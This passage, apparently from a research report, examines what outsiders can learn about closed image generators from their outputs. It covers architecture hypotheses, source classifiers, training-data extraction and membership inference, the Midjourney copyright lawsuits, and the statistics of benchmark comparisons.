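Lin and colleagues considered a diffusion-based tokenizer like the one in GPT-ImgEval and a "residual next-scale" tokenizer, the kind VAR uses. They thought the next-scale tokenizer was more likely because its tokens fit naturally into a language model. The engineering argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it on GPT-4o's images.

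The two papers agree that GPT-4o has an autoregressive core but disagree about what follows it. Yan and colleagues propose continuous tokens and a diffusion model, while Lin and colleagues lean towards discrete tokens that build the picture from coarse to fine. OpenAI's statement that the generator is autoregressive supports the shared conclusion but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

The whiteboard diagram in OpenAI's launch post, which Yan and colleagues call an "easter-egg", supports their conclusion about the architecture. The diagram is unconfirmed, but it may be better evidence than their classifier. In a footnote to *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) wrote that there was no definitive evidence about the architecture and declined to speculate.

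### BLIP3-o, an open model built on the hypothesis

A team from Salesforce and several universities soon built a model similar to the one GPT-ImgEval proposed. In *BLIP3-o*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite the hypothesis that GPT-4o passes tokens through an autoregressive model and then a diffusion model, and say this hypothesis motivated their design.

BLIP3-o builds on Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight language model that can interpret images, and leaves its weights unchanged. The diffusion model trained for the larger version of BLIP3-o has 1.4 billion parameters. The language model turns the prompt into visual features, which the diffusion model uses to produce 64 lists of numbers describing the picture's content. A second diffusion model turns those lists into pixels.

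Even proof that GPT-4o combines autoregression and diffusion would leave much of its design unknown to outsiders. Chen and colleagues compared three versions of such a design, which differed in how they represented images and in what the generator was trained to predict. The version they chose followed prompts best, but another scored best on an automatic measure of visual quality.

BLIP3-o's larger version scored 0.84 on GenEval, a test of prompt following, the same score Yan and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. This shows that the hypothesised design can work well, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI used it, because other designs also work. Janus-Pro, which predicts discrete tokens and has no diffusion stage, scored 0.80.

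The BLIP3-o team also fine-tuned its model on about 60,000 prompt-image pairs it had produced with GPT-4o, and reported that the model quickly adapted to GPT-4o's style. Any resemblance between the two models' images may therefore come from imitation. BLIP3-o would also be a poor training example for an architecture classifier, which might label GPT-4o's images "autoregressive plus diffusion" only because BLIP3-o had learned to copy them.

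Researchers could avoid that problem by training the smaller BLIP3-o without the GPT-4o images, since the team published its code and all the data for that version. They can't do this with the larger version because its training data included about 30 million proprietary images, even though the paper's title includes the words "fully open".

### Recognising a service from its images

Recognising which service made a picture is much easier than working out how the service is built. Peng and colleagues tested this on four closed services: OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0. Each simple prompt named one kind of object, and they kept the 197 objects for which all four services returned a picture. They trained classifiers on 157 of these objects and tested them on the other 40, with one image per service for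 each object.

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, identified the right service about 70% of the time. A small network using only 38 measurements of texture, such as how often neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, averaged 98.3% over three training runs, or about 157 of the 160 test images. It still reached 97.3% when the researchers added four open-weight models, for a total of eight options.

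People find this much harder. In a separate test with pairs of open-weight models, 69 participants studied example images from both models and then chose the source of ten new ones. They were right 63% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. A hint to compare style, texture and background raised the average to 72% in a second group.

The results for closed services come from a small set of images made with particular settings. The researchers used official APIs for OpenAI and Alibaba, and Poe, a third-party platform, for Google and xAI. They set GPT Image to high quality and Grok to medium. They turned off prompt expansion and visible watermarks for Qwen, but invisible watermarks or other processing could still have helped the network identify the source of an image. The network might do worse on images made with other settings.

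Even a classifier that identified every image's source correctly wouldn't reveal the architecture. The classifier learned to match images to service names, which it could have done just as well if all four services used the same design with different training images. The open-weight models in the study show that similar pictures can come from different designs. FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512 both use diffusion transformers that generate compressed representations, while HiDream-O1's developers describe it as working at the pixel level. When Peng and colleagues left FLUX.2-dev out of the training set, the classifier assigned 58% of its images to HiDream-O1 and only 10% to Qwen-Image-2512.

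The classifier's labels also changed little with the generation settings. It recognised more than 99% of FLUX.2-dev's images whether the model took 25, 50 or 75 steps, so one cannot infer the number of steps from the labels.

Source recognition can still help testers compare two services that supposedly offer the same model. A researcher could train a classifier on pictures from midjourney.com and from Youchuan, the Chinese platform that offers Midjourney's models. If a good classifier did no better than guessing on new pictures, the two services would probably be returning very similar images. If it could tell them apart, the researcher still wouldn't know whether the difference came from the model, the prompt rewriting or the post-processing.

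### DALL-E 2's "hidden vocabulary"

The text encoder is harder to observe than the decoder, because outsiders can see its effects only in the images that the whole system produces. In 2022, Daras and Dimakis claimed in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that the model had its own vocabulary. They asked DALL-E 2 for scenes with written dialogue, such as two farmers talking about vegetables. The dialogue in the images was gibberish, and they used some of it as new prompts. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" tended to produce birds, and another nonsense phrase sometimes produced insects. They suggested that the farmers had been discussing birds eating their vegetables.

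Critics soon offered more ordinary explanations. Benjamin Hilton tested the phrases and argued on Twitter that their supposed meanings often disappeared when he added other words, and that some of the matches were probably chance. Others noted that text encoders break unfamiliar words into fragments. "Apo" and "plo" begin Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of two bird families, so those fragments may have been enough to produce images of birds.

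In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022), Raphaël Millière then showed that people could make such words deliberately. He joined parts of the words for "bird" in several European languages and got pictures of birds. This supports the idea that DALL-E 2 responded to familiar fragments rather than a secret language, though it doesn't explain every phrase that Daras and Dimakis reported.

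Outsiders learned little from the dispute about which encoder DALL-E 2 used, because most text encoders split words into fragments and many learned from text that included foreign languages and scientific names. OpenAI had already published the main design of DALL-E 2. More recent work has focused on identifying whole models. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Lee, Koo and Kwak, who found that vague prompts expose preferences specific to each model. These preferences could come from the encoder, the generator's training images or a prompt rewriter.

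Testers can sometimes rule out a simple hypothesis about a service's text encoder. For example, the original CLIP text encoder, which early versions of Stable Diffusion used, reads at most 77 tokens. A tester could write a longer prompt that mentions a purple umbrella only after that point. If the umbrella appears reliably, the service isn't just truncating the prompt and passing it to that encoder. But it could still be using CLIP if it condenses the prompt first.

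Spelling mistakes are less informative. OpenAI suspected that DALL-E 3's mistakes came partly from its T5 encoder, but many other encoders also group letters together, so an outsider couldn't have identified T5 from the mistakes. Even identical images can come from different encoders, as in the earlier example of a scrambled encoder.

### What outputs can narrow down

Outsiders learn most when an observation rules out a possible design. GPT-4o's editing tool let users mark a small part of a picture with a brush, but Yan and colleagues found that colours and textures could also change outside the marked area. The service therefore can't have been copying all the unmarked pixels from the original into the result. This conclusion doesn't depend on a classifier or any assumption about diffusion, but it applies only to the service as it worked in April 2025.

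GPT-4o's tendency to sharpen blurry pictures is harder to interpret because two explanations fit what Yan and colleagues observed. They suggest that the service may contain an upscaler, or that the model may have learned from mostly sharp images.

Outsiders can't determine a model's parameter count from its outputs, because a developer could add a billion weights set to zero, in places where they have no effect, without changing any picture. They can't estimate it reliably from image quality either. In the comparison published by Chen and colleagues, smaller models sometimes scored higher on GenEval than larger ones. Show-o, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 0.68, while EMU3, with 8 billion, scored 0.66. BLIP3-o, which the team calls a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 0.81, narrowly beating the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro.

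## Finding out what a model was trained on

An image generator can reproduce a picture from its training set almost exactly, so its output sometimes reveals part of its training data. How much this helps depends on what someone wants to know. An illustrator may want to know whether the developer used a particular drawing. A researcher studying bias needs the overall make-up of the training set, such as the share of photographs from each country. A court or regulator may ask whether the set contained illegal images or works used without permission.

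| Question | Evidence that would settle it | What outsiders can try without the data |
|---|---|---|
| Was this image in the set? | The full set, searched for the image and for cropped or resized copies | Looking for near-copies; membership inference |
| What was the set's make-up? | The full set or a random sample of it | Reading the developer's summary; studying outputs, which filters and prompt rewriting also affect |
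| Did it contain illegal or unlicensed material? | The full set, plus fingerprints of known illegal images or records of licences | Looking for near-copies of well-known works; almost nothing for illegal images |

Almost any set of a billion web images will contain copyrighted works, since copyright covers most photographs and drawings automatically. Disputes are usually about which works a developer used and whether it had permission. A generated image can help identify the works used, but it can't show whether the developer had permission.

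### Near-copies from Midjourney and DALL-E 3

In late 2023, the film artist Reid Southen began asking an early version of Midjourney V6 for scenes from well-known films. Mind Matters' *Cyber Plagiarism* (2024) quotes one prompt that included the words "Joaquin Phoenix Joker movie, 2019, screenshot from a movie". Several of Southen's prompts produced images nearly identical to actual shots.

Southen then worked with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus on less direct prompts. In January 2024, they reported in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that descriptions naming neither a film nor a character still produced Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian. Even the single word "screencap", with only routine settings added, produced images that closely resembled film frames. They also tested DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, where the prompt "animated toys" returned a range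 of recognisable characters.

Marcus and Southen found hundreds of recognisable characters in two weeks and published a selection. They chose prompts likely to produce copies, and they don't report how many attempts failed. Their examples prove that both services could produce such images but don't show how often an ordinary customer would get one. Marcus later wrote that a journalist at Tom's Hardware had replicated the gist of the results.

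The examples also differ in how much they prove. A new picture of Darth Vader shows that the model learned what Darth Vader looks like, but it could have learned that from posters or fan art. One of the closest matches in the article was to a promotional photograph of a Hot Toys figure, not to a film.

A near-copy of a specific frame is much stronger evidence. The word "screencap" doesn't specify an actor's pose, the camera angle or the lighting, and random noise is extremely unlikely to supply all three correctly. A prompt rewriter could add some details, but it would need to describe the frame very precisely. Most likely, the model was trained on the frame, though perhaps from a trailer or a review rather than a copy of the film.

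A reproduced image is weaker evidence of what a model was trained on when the service can search the web. The thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0 searches before drawing, and if the service passes the pictures it finds to the image model, the model might reproduce one that was never in its training set. It might also copy a reference image that a user uploads. Testers can avoid both problems by turning off search and using only text prompts.

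Failing to find a near-copy of a picture is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. The model may have learned from the picture without memorising it, or a filter may be hiding the copy. Marcus and Southen describe a DALL-E 3 prompt that first produced C-3PO, the Star Wars robot, and later produced a refusal. Someone who began testing after that change would have found no copy, even if the model and its training data were the same. A prompt rewriter could have a similar effect by replacing a character's name with a generic description. Testers may also lose access, as Southen did when Midjourney banned his accounts.

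### How often models reproduce their training images

Measuring how often copying happens is much easier when the training data is public. In the best-known early attempt, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, generated 500 pictures from each, and looked for near-copies. A strict automatic measure found 94, or about one for every 3,700 captions.

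Carlini and colleagues chose duplicated images because models are more likely to memorise them, so the rate of near-copies was probably much lower for typical training images. If an artist can't get a near-copy of a drawing, the developer may still have trained the model on it.

They also ran a more controlled experiment with CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures with 50,000 in its training set. They trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of those pictures, and generated about a million images. By comparing the generated images with the training set, they recovered 1,280 different pictures, or about 2.6% of the set.

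Both experiments required a training set the researchers could search. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) also points out this limitation. If the training set is undisclosed, a tester can recognise a near-copy only by finding the original elsewhere, which is easy for a famous film and very hard for a photograph from a deleted blog. Tests of closed models will therefore tend to find copies of famous works, even if the models have memorised many obscure ones.

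In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) used a method that needed far less computing to extract training images from several systems, including Midjourney v4. Some were "template verbatims", his term for outputs that reproduce most of a training image but change part of it, such as the pattern on a product in a photograph. A simple comparison can miss these because the tester has to find the original and ignore the part that changed. Webster found them even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

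These rates are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models released in 2022 or earlier. GPT Image 2.6 and Midjourney V8.2 may copy their training images more or less often.

### Membership inference

A membership inference test tries to determine whether an image was in the training set even if the model never reproduces it. The idea is that a model usually makes smaller errors on images it saw in training. For the flow-matching models described earlier, the tester mixes the image x₀ with noise ε, gives the mixture x_t and a caption c to the model, and measures the error in its prediction v:

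L(x₀) = average over t and ε of ‖v(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

A low L suggests that the image was in the training set. The tester normally needs the weights to calculate L, because commercial services don't accept half-noised images or return the model's internal predictions.

Some images, such as a photograph of a clear blue sky, also have a low L because they are easy to predict. Researchers can account for this with the 16 CIFAR-10 models, because each picture was in the training set of about half of them. They can compare the error on the same picture between models trained on it and models that weren't. Outsiders can't afford to train 16 versions of a large commercial generator, even if they have its training data.

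According to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), text-to-image models overfit more strongly to images paired with their captions than to images alone, so a test should also work better with the original caption. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on synthetic captions that it hasn't published, so an artist who tested a drawing with the caption from a personal website would probably be using the wrong text.

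Researchers have proposed several substitutes that need only black-box access. One method in the survey uses a service that makes variations of an uploaded picture. The tester uploads the same picture many times, averages the variations and compares the average with the original, on the theory that the service reproduces training images more consistently than other images.

*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) assumes that the tester can only send text and receive images. Its method varies the wording of the prompt and looks for differences in how the model responds around training images and around other images. The researchers say this gives a much clearer signal than altering the image. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) presents another black-box method, which can test a single image or a collection and works with different model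 designs.

These methods are promising, but they are harder to apply to a commercial service than to a research model. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recreate its own pictures, the copies differed so much from the originals that a small effect of training could easily have been missed. Changing the prompt's wording may also have no effect if the service rewrites every version into the same long description.

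The choice of comparison images can make a test look better than it is. If the training images come from an old web collection and the unseen images are photographs from last month, a test could separate the two groups by camera quality or fashion without detecting anything about training. *GenAI Confessions* addresses this with STROLL, a dataset of image pairs with matching content. A test that still works on such pairs is much more likely to be detecting whether an image was in the training data.

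A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a test for whether an image was in the training data, because even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. For example, a hypothetical test might catch 60% of training images and wrongly flag 5% of others. If a photographer tests 1,000 pictures and the developer trained on 100 of them, the test will flag about 60 correctly and 45 wrongly. About 43% of the flagged pictures would be false alarms, which is far too many to accuse the developer of using any particular one.

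Outsiders can't properly measure these error rates for a closed model, because they would need some images they know were in the training set and some they know were not. Pictures taken after the model's release can serve as the second group, but only the developer can reliably supply the first. Error rates measured on Stable Diffusion might not apply to Midjourney, because the two developers may have removed duplicates or written captions differently.

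A photographer could get better evidence by planning ahead. Suppose she takes 200 pairs of very similar pictures, tosses a coin to decide which of each pair to publish, and keeps the other private. When a new model comes out, she runs a membership test on all 400. If the developer used none of them, the published picture should score higher in about 100 pairs, give or take 14. If it scored higher in 130, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The coin toss matters because photographers usually publish their better shots, which might score higher even if the developer hadn't used them. Such a result would show that the developer probably used some of her published pictures, but not which ones.

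### Searching an open dataset

A dataset that anyone can search provides far more direct evidence. LAION-5B, used to train Stable Diffusion and other models, contains more than five billion links to web images, according to 404 Media. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) checked the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most American institutions cannot legally view such images, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, so researchers use hashing instead. A program such as PhotoDNA converts each picture into a short fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images.

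The investigation found more than 1,000 abuse images, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). The true number was probably higher, because the team examined only part of the dataset and fingerprints can't identify abuse images that nobody has reported.

The finding about the dataset is very strong, but it doesn't establish what a particular model was trained on. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states in its title that models were trained on child abuse material. Whether a specific model was depends on which part of LAION-5B its developer downloaded and what the developer filtered out. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the whole dataset certainly had such material unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it.

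No outsider could run this check on GPT Image or Midjourney, because there is no list of training images to search. Midjourney says it filters its training data for abuse material, but outsiders can't verify this. Testing the model's outputs wouldn't show whether the training data contained such material, because generators can combine things they learned separately. Trying to produce such images would also be illegal in many countries.

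LAION-5B is an exception even among datasets for open-weight models, since most developers who release weights, including Alibaba and Black Forest Labs, don't release the training data. Researchers can use the weights to run membership tests on such models, which is an advantage over Midjourney. But they can't search the training sets for abuse images, and they can't search Midjourney's either.

Because LAION-5B was open, outsiders were able to find a serious problem with its images, and its maintainers had a chance to fix it. An undisclosed dataset may contain more such images or fewer, and we can't tell which from the lack of a public scandal.

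### What the lawsuits against Midjourney have brought out

Courts can make a developer hand over data that it would never publish. Midjourney faces two sets of copyright claims in California. Sarah Andersen and other artists are suing Midjourney, Stability AI, DeviantArt and Runway. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, Warner Bros. followed in September, and the court has combined the studios' cases.

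The studios started with the same kind of evidence as Marcus and Southen. Their complaint includes the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), they argued that Midjourney couldn't produce countless images of their characters without training on their works. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show which files Midjourney used or where it got them.

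In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney (2025) said it had trained its models on "billions of publicly available images", of which only a small fraction might contain frames from the studios' films and shows. It argued that such training is fair use, which in American law allows some copying without permission. This defence doesn't depend on denying that it used copyrighted works, so Midjourney had little reason to hide their use. The "small fraction" is less informative, since even a tenth of one percent of two billion images would be two million.

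A court order of September 29, 2026 should give the studios much better evidence. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), Midjourney must give their lawyers and experts a complete copy of the datasets behind its image models v4 to v8 and its video model, including captions and metadata. Midjourney must also provide a list of the contents, and a named person whom the studios' lawyers can question must swear that the company left nothing out.

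If Midjourney complies fully, the studios' experts will be able to search for individual films and estimate the overall make-up of the data. The public won't be able to, though some findings may appear in later filings or at trial. A settlement could keep most of them secret.

The artists have had some access for longer. By January 2026, Midjourney had largely finished handing over the relevant training data and had let the artists' side inspect source code, according to the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). However, that data covered only datasets that came from LAION. In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025) had limited the artists to those.

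In that dispute, Midjourney told the artists that it had selected training images by filtering LAION-400M and LAION-5B, and that statement is now public. An artist who finds a drawing in those datasets therefore has some reason to think Midjourney used it, though the filters may have removed it. Because of the filters, Thiel's findings don't show that Midjourney trained on abuse images. An artist who finds nothing in LAION may still have work in Midjourney's other sources.

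Training data can be hard to use even after a developer provides it. The artists say Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion's weights, gave them about 100 terabytes of data in more than 260,000 files, without a guide to which models used which files. Stability AI replied that it had supplied the data as it normally keeps it, and that the artists' requests didn't cover a guide. The artists also said they had struggled to find a qualified machine-learning expert willing to testify.

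Both sets of claims were still open in late October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). In the studios' case, Midjourney has asked the judge to reject the claim that it is liable for contributing to its users' infringement, but not the claim about training. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios oppose the request. It was pending in mid-October. In the artists' case, the court has scheduled a hearing for February 17, 2027, on whether it can decide any issues without a trial, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

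### Test data in the training set

Unknown training data also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. A benchmark is supposed to measure how a model handles requests it hasn't seen before. If the test's captions and pictures were in the training set, the model may score well partly because it memorized them.

In one test of DALL-E 3, OpenAI used 4,096 captions from MSCOCO, a public collection of photographs with captions written by people. In a footnote, Betker and colleagues write that they didn't specifically train the model on MSCOCO, but also didn't search the training data for its images, so some may have been included. Developers can easily collect such images by accident because many websites reuse pictures from public collections.

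DALL-E 3 had a CLIP score of 32.0 on these captions, compared with 31.4 for DALL-E 2 and 30.5 for Stable Diffusion XL. Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole 0.6-point lead over DALL-E 2. If each leaked caption raised its image's score by 3 points, about a fifth of the captions would have to have leaked to produce that lead. The older models may have benefited from leakage too. But the lead is small enough that modest leakage could account for part of it.

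OpenAI also used 250 MSCOCO captions when it asked people which images looked more coherent. DALL-E 3 scored 71.0 on a chess-style rating scale, ahead of Midjourney 5.2 at 48.9. The raters didn't see the captions, so a memorized caption couldn't help directly, but a memorized photograph might look more coherent than a new picture. The footnote doesn't affect DALL-E 3's larger leads on DrawBench, which uses different prompts. OpenAI doesn't say whether it checked for those prompts either.

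Researchers could check a searchable training set for the test images and remove the affected questions. If the model is closed, they can write new prompts after its release, but running even a private benchmark on the developer's service may add those prompts to the next version's training data. Midjourney, for example, trains on its users' prompts.

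## Measuring capability through an API

Most comparisons of closed and open image generators use benchmarks, in which a tester sends a fixed list of prompts to each model and scores the pictures. This requires no access to weights or training data, although leaked test prompts can inflate a score. When a model is tested through an API, the pictures come from the whole service, including its filters and prompt rewriting, as it ran on the day of the test with the settings the tester chose. A score for an open-weight model usually describes files that other people can run again.

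### How GenEval turns prompts into a score

GenEval, which Ghosh and colleagues published in 2023, has 553 short prompts in six categories: single objects, two objects, counting, colours, position and attribute binding (giving each of two objects its own colour). The tester normally generates four images per prompt. For a position prompt such as a cow left of a stop sign, an object-detection program looks for both objects in each image and compares their locations. An image gets credit only if it meets every requirement in the prompt, and its visual appeal doesn't affect the score.

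The score in each category is the share of images that pass, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores. Yan and colleagues reported GPT-4o's category scores, in the order above, as 0.99, 0.92, 0.85, 0.92, 0.75 and 0.61, and its overall score as 0.84.

Many newer benchmarks use a vision-language model, a language model that can also examine pictures, as the judge. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs 1,080 long prompts with about 13,500 yes-or-no questions, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answers. This method gives partial credit and works for complicated scenes, but it depends on a closed judge. The paper also reports scores from open-weight judges in case closed ones become unavailable. Those scores can help readers check whether Gemini favoured Google's own Nano Banana Pro, which came first.

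Judges of this kind make many mistakes on individual pictures. In *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the better judge of prompt following agreed with people 71% of the time when choosing between two images. Its ranking of 16 models was much closer to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.91. Random mistakes largely average out over thousands of pictures, but a consistent preference for one model's style would not.

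### How prompt rewriting changes a comparison

Betker and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of prompt rewriting when they tested DALL-E 3 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately awkward prompts. They generated four images per prompt with each of three models, and a vision-language model judged whether each image was correct. They then had GPT-4 expand the prompts and repeated the test, but the judge still compared the images with the original prompts.

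| Model | Original prompts | Expanded prompts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% | 10.6 |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% | 3.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% | 4.2 |

One DrawBench prompt is "Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter." GPT-4 rewrote this as a description of a pizza counter where a customer holds a gigantic coin and the cashier hands over a tiny pizza. Because GPT-4 had already interpreted the prompt, the image model only had to draw the scene described.

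A comparison can mislead if only one service rewrites prompts. DALL-E 2 beat Stable Diffusion XL by 2.1 points on the original prompts and by 1.3 on the expanded ones. Expanding only DALL-E 2's prompts would have widened its lead to 5.5 points, while expanding only Stable Diffusion XL's would have put that model ahead by 2.1. A tester who didn't know about the rewriting would have attributed the difference to the image models.

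Testers can't correct for the gain from rewriting by subtracting a standard amount, because the gain ranged from 3.4 to 10.6 points. DALL-E 3 probably gained the most because OpenAI had trained it on long, detailed captions.

Giving every model the same expanded prompt isn't entirely neutral. Betker and colleagues did this when they had people compare DALL-E 3 with Midjourney 5.2. DALL-E 3 led by 258 points for prompt following on a chess-style rating scale, which implies it would win about 82% of comparisons. Some of that lead may have come from using prompts written in the style DALL-E 3 was trained on.

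Li and colleagues found a different pattern when OpenAI's o3 language model rewrote their prompts. They reported these average scores, out of 100, on prompts that require reasoning.

| Model | Access | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Krea-dev | Open-weight | 44.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen-Image | Open-weight | 49.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-Image | API-only | 69.0 | 79.9 |
| Nano Banana | API-only | 73.6 | 78.2 |

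When o3, an outside language model, rewrote the prompts, Nano Banana's lead over Qwen-Image shrank by about three quarters, from 24.3 points to 5.5. The researchers conclude that the closed models already had stronger reasoning. That is plausible, but the API results would also fit if the closed models' services were already rewriting the original prompts, in which case o3 partly repeated that work.

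Rewriting a prompt can also lower a score. Liang and colleagues tested the open-weight ERNIE-Image-Turbo on 2,000 prompts that asked for written text. It scored 0.65 for character accuracy with its prompt enhancer and 0.75 without it. The researchers suggest that enhancers add text the user did not request.

They offer the same explanation for GPT Image 2, which scored only 0.56 on that measure despite sharing the top score for following general prompts. It drew most of the requested characters but also many others. However, they also list Seedream 4.5 among the affected services, and it had the highest text score, 0.79. Testers could switch off ERNIE's enhancer to measure its effect, but they had no such comparison for GPT Image 2.

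Some closed services make prompt rewriting easier to study. Ideogram and Alibaba's Qwen API let users turn it off. DALL-E 3's API rewrote every prompt but returned the new wording with the image, so a tester could give that wording to an open-weight model and compare the two models on the same text. Midjourney's website, by contrast, appears to shorten long prompts while displaying the original. If a service neither shows the final prompt nor lets users turn rewriting off, a tester can ask it to leave the wording alone but can't confirm that it did.

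### Is 0.84 better than 0.83?

Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a GenEval score of 0.84 and HiDream-I1, an open-weight model, 0.83. Another set of similar prompts, or another set of images, would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of such chance differences. For a pass rate p measured on n independent prompts, it is roughly:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

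With p = 0.84 and n = 553, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16/553), or about 0.016. HiDream-I1's is also about 0.016. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.016² + 0.016²), or about 0.022. The gap of 0.01 is less than half of that, so it could easily be due to chance. By the usual rule of thumb, a gap would need to be about two standard errors, or 0.044, to be convincing.

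This calculation is conservative because it treats the four images from each prompt as one observation. If all 2,212 images were independent, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 0.011, which is still larger than the gap. Liang and colleagues list GenEval as having 3,200 prompts instead of 553, but even that many would give a standard error of about 0.009. Comparing the models prompt by prompt could reduce the noise somewhat, since both received the same prompts.

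The category scores are more informative here than the totals. GPT-4o scored 0.75 on position and HiDream-I1 scored 0.60. With 100 prompts in that category, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o was better at placing objects, although the largest of six gaps tends to be inflated by chance. HiDream-I1 led on attribute binding, 0.72 to 0.61, but that gap is only about 1.7 standard errors.

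The same method shows that the DrawBench comparison established little about DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL. DrawBench has 200 prompts, so the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, more than twice DALL-E 2's lead on the original prompts. When Betker and colleagues had people compare DrawBench images, Stable Diffusion XL came out ahead. They used human raters partly because their automated judge did no better than chance on some tasks, including counting. More prompts would reduce the noise but wouldn't correct the judge's counting errors.

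Using a fixed seed helps testers isolate the effect of changing a prompt, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty caused by random variation. Repeating a test with the same seed gives almost no new information about how much results vary by chance, so testers need different seeds to measure that. Chance can still affect two models differently when they share a seed, because each model turns its starting noise into a different picture.

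### When some images are missing

Closed services sometimes refuse harmless benchmark prompts. Liang and colleagues sent 2,000 text-rendering prompts to GPT Image 2 and received 1,982 images. They attribute such losses to safety filters and copyright restrictions. They left the missing images out of the average so that these policies wouldn't lower the models' scores for drawing ability.

The missing images could have been all correct, all wrong or anything in between, so the score for the full set of prompts lies within a range. If a service returns r images for n prompts, and those images average s on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

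lowest possible score = rs/n

highest possible score = (rs + n − r)/n

GPT Image 2 perfectly drew 57% of the pieces of text requested in the images it returned. Because 18 images are missing, the full score must lie between 56.5% and 57.4%, a range narrow enough to ignore for most purposes. The range is always as wide as the share of missing images. If the service had refused 20% of the prompts and the model had still scored 57% on the rest, the full score could be anywhere from 45.6% to 65.6%.

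Even a 2% loss matters when models score almost the same, as they did on the benchmark's 2,000 general prompts. A judge checked each picture against a list of requirements.

| Model | Images returned | Published score | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 1,961 | 0.97 | 0.951 | 0.971 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1,964 | 0.97 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1,993 | 0.96 | 0.957 | 0.960 |

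GPT Image 2 appears to beat Seedream 4.5, but the ranges overlap, so the missing images could reverse the order. The extremes of these ranges are unlikely, since a model that gets 97% right on other prompts would probably not fail every refused one. But refused prompts aren't a random sample. For example, a copyright filter would probably block more prompts in the benchmark's famous characters category than among landscapes.

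Testers can also limit the comparison to prompts for which every service returned an image, as Peng and colleagues did with their 197 objects. This gives all models the same test, but the results don't cover the kinds of prompts that services refuse.

### Less variety from GPT Image

Some API measurements show that models differ but not why. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) presents a watermark that is applied by generating several images and choosing one. The method works better when images made from the same prompt differ, so the researchers measured how similar they were.

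The study used 300 prompts and requested eight candidate images for each from GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at its low-quality setting. An encoder turned every image into a list of numbers, which were used to calculate the cosine similarity between images from the same prompt. A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. The average was 0.573 for GPT Image and 0.222 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The study also notes that eight GPT Image pictures of two women with umbrellas had more similar layouts than the open models' pictures.

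The two figures aren't fully comparable. The Stable Diffusion figure came from 200 prompts with 16 images each. More importantly, the researchers had trained the encoder to distinguish images made from the same prompt, using only images from Stable Diffusion XL, so it might detect differences better in images from the related Stable Diffusion 2.1 than in those from GPT Image. The similarity scores also depend heavily on the encoder. With CLIP, a widely used encoder, the average for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 0.863. GPT Image's pictures probably vary less, given the large gap and the visible similarity in layout, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

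Even an exact measurement wouldn't explain the difference, because several hidden causes could produce the same result. A tester with the full system could examine each cause separately.

| Possible cause of low variety | How a tester with the full system could check |
|---|---|
| The rewriter adds the same details every time | Generate images with and without rewriting |
| Late training favoured the kinds of pictures that raters liked | Compare versions of the model from before and after that training |
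| The generation settings favour close prompt following over variety | Change the settings and measure again |
| The service makes several pictures and returns the one a scoring program prefers | Examine the pictures it discarded |

API users can rule out a few simpler explanations, for example by repeating the test at high quality or using several encoders on the same images.

An open-weight release doesn't always allow every check in the table, because developers often publish only the final version of a model. But the tester can at least change the generation settings and control the prompt.

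### Studies that left closed models out

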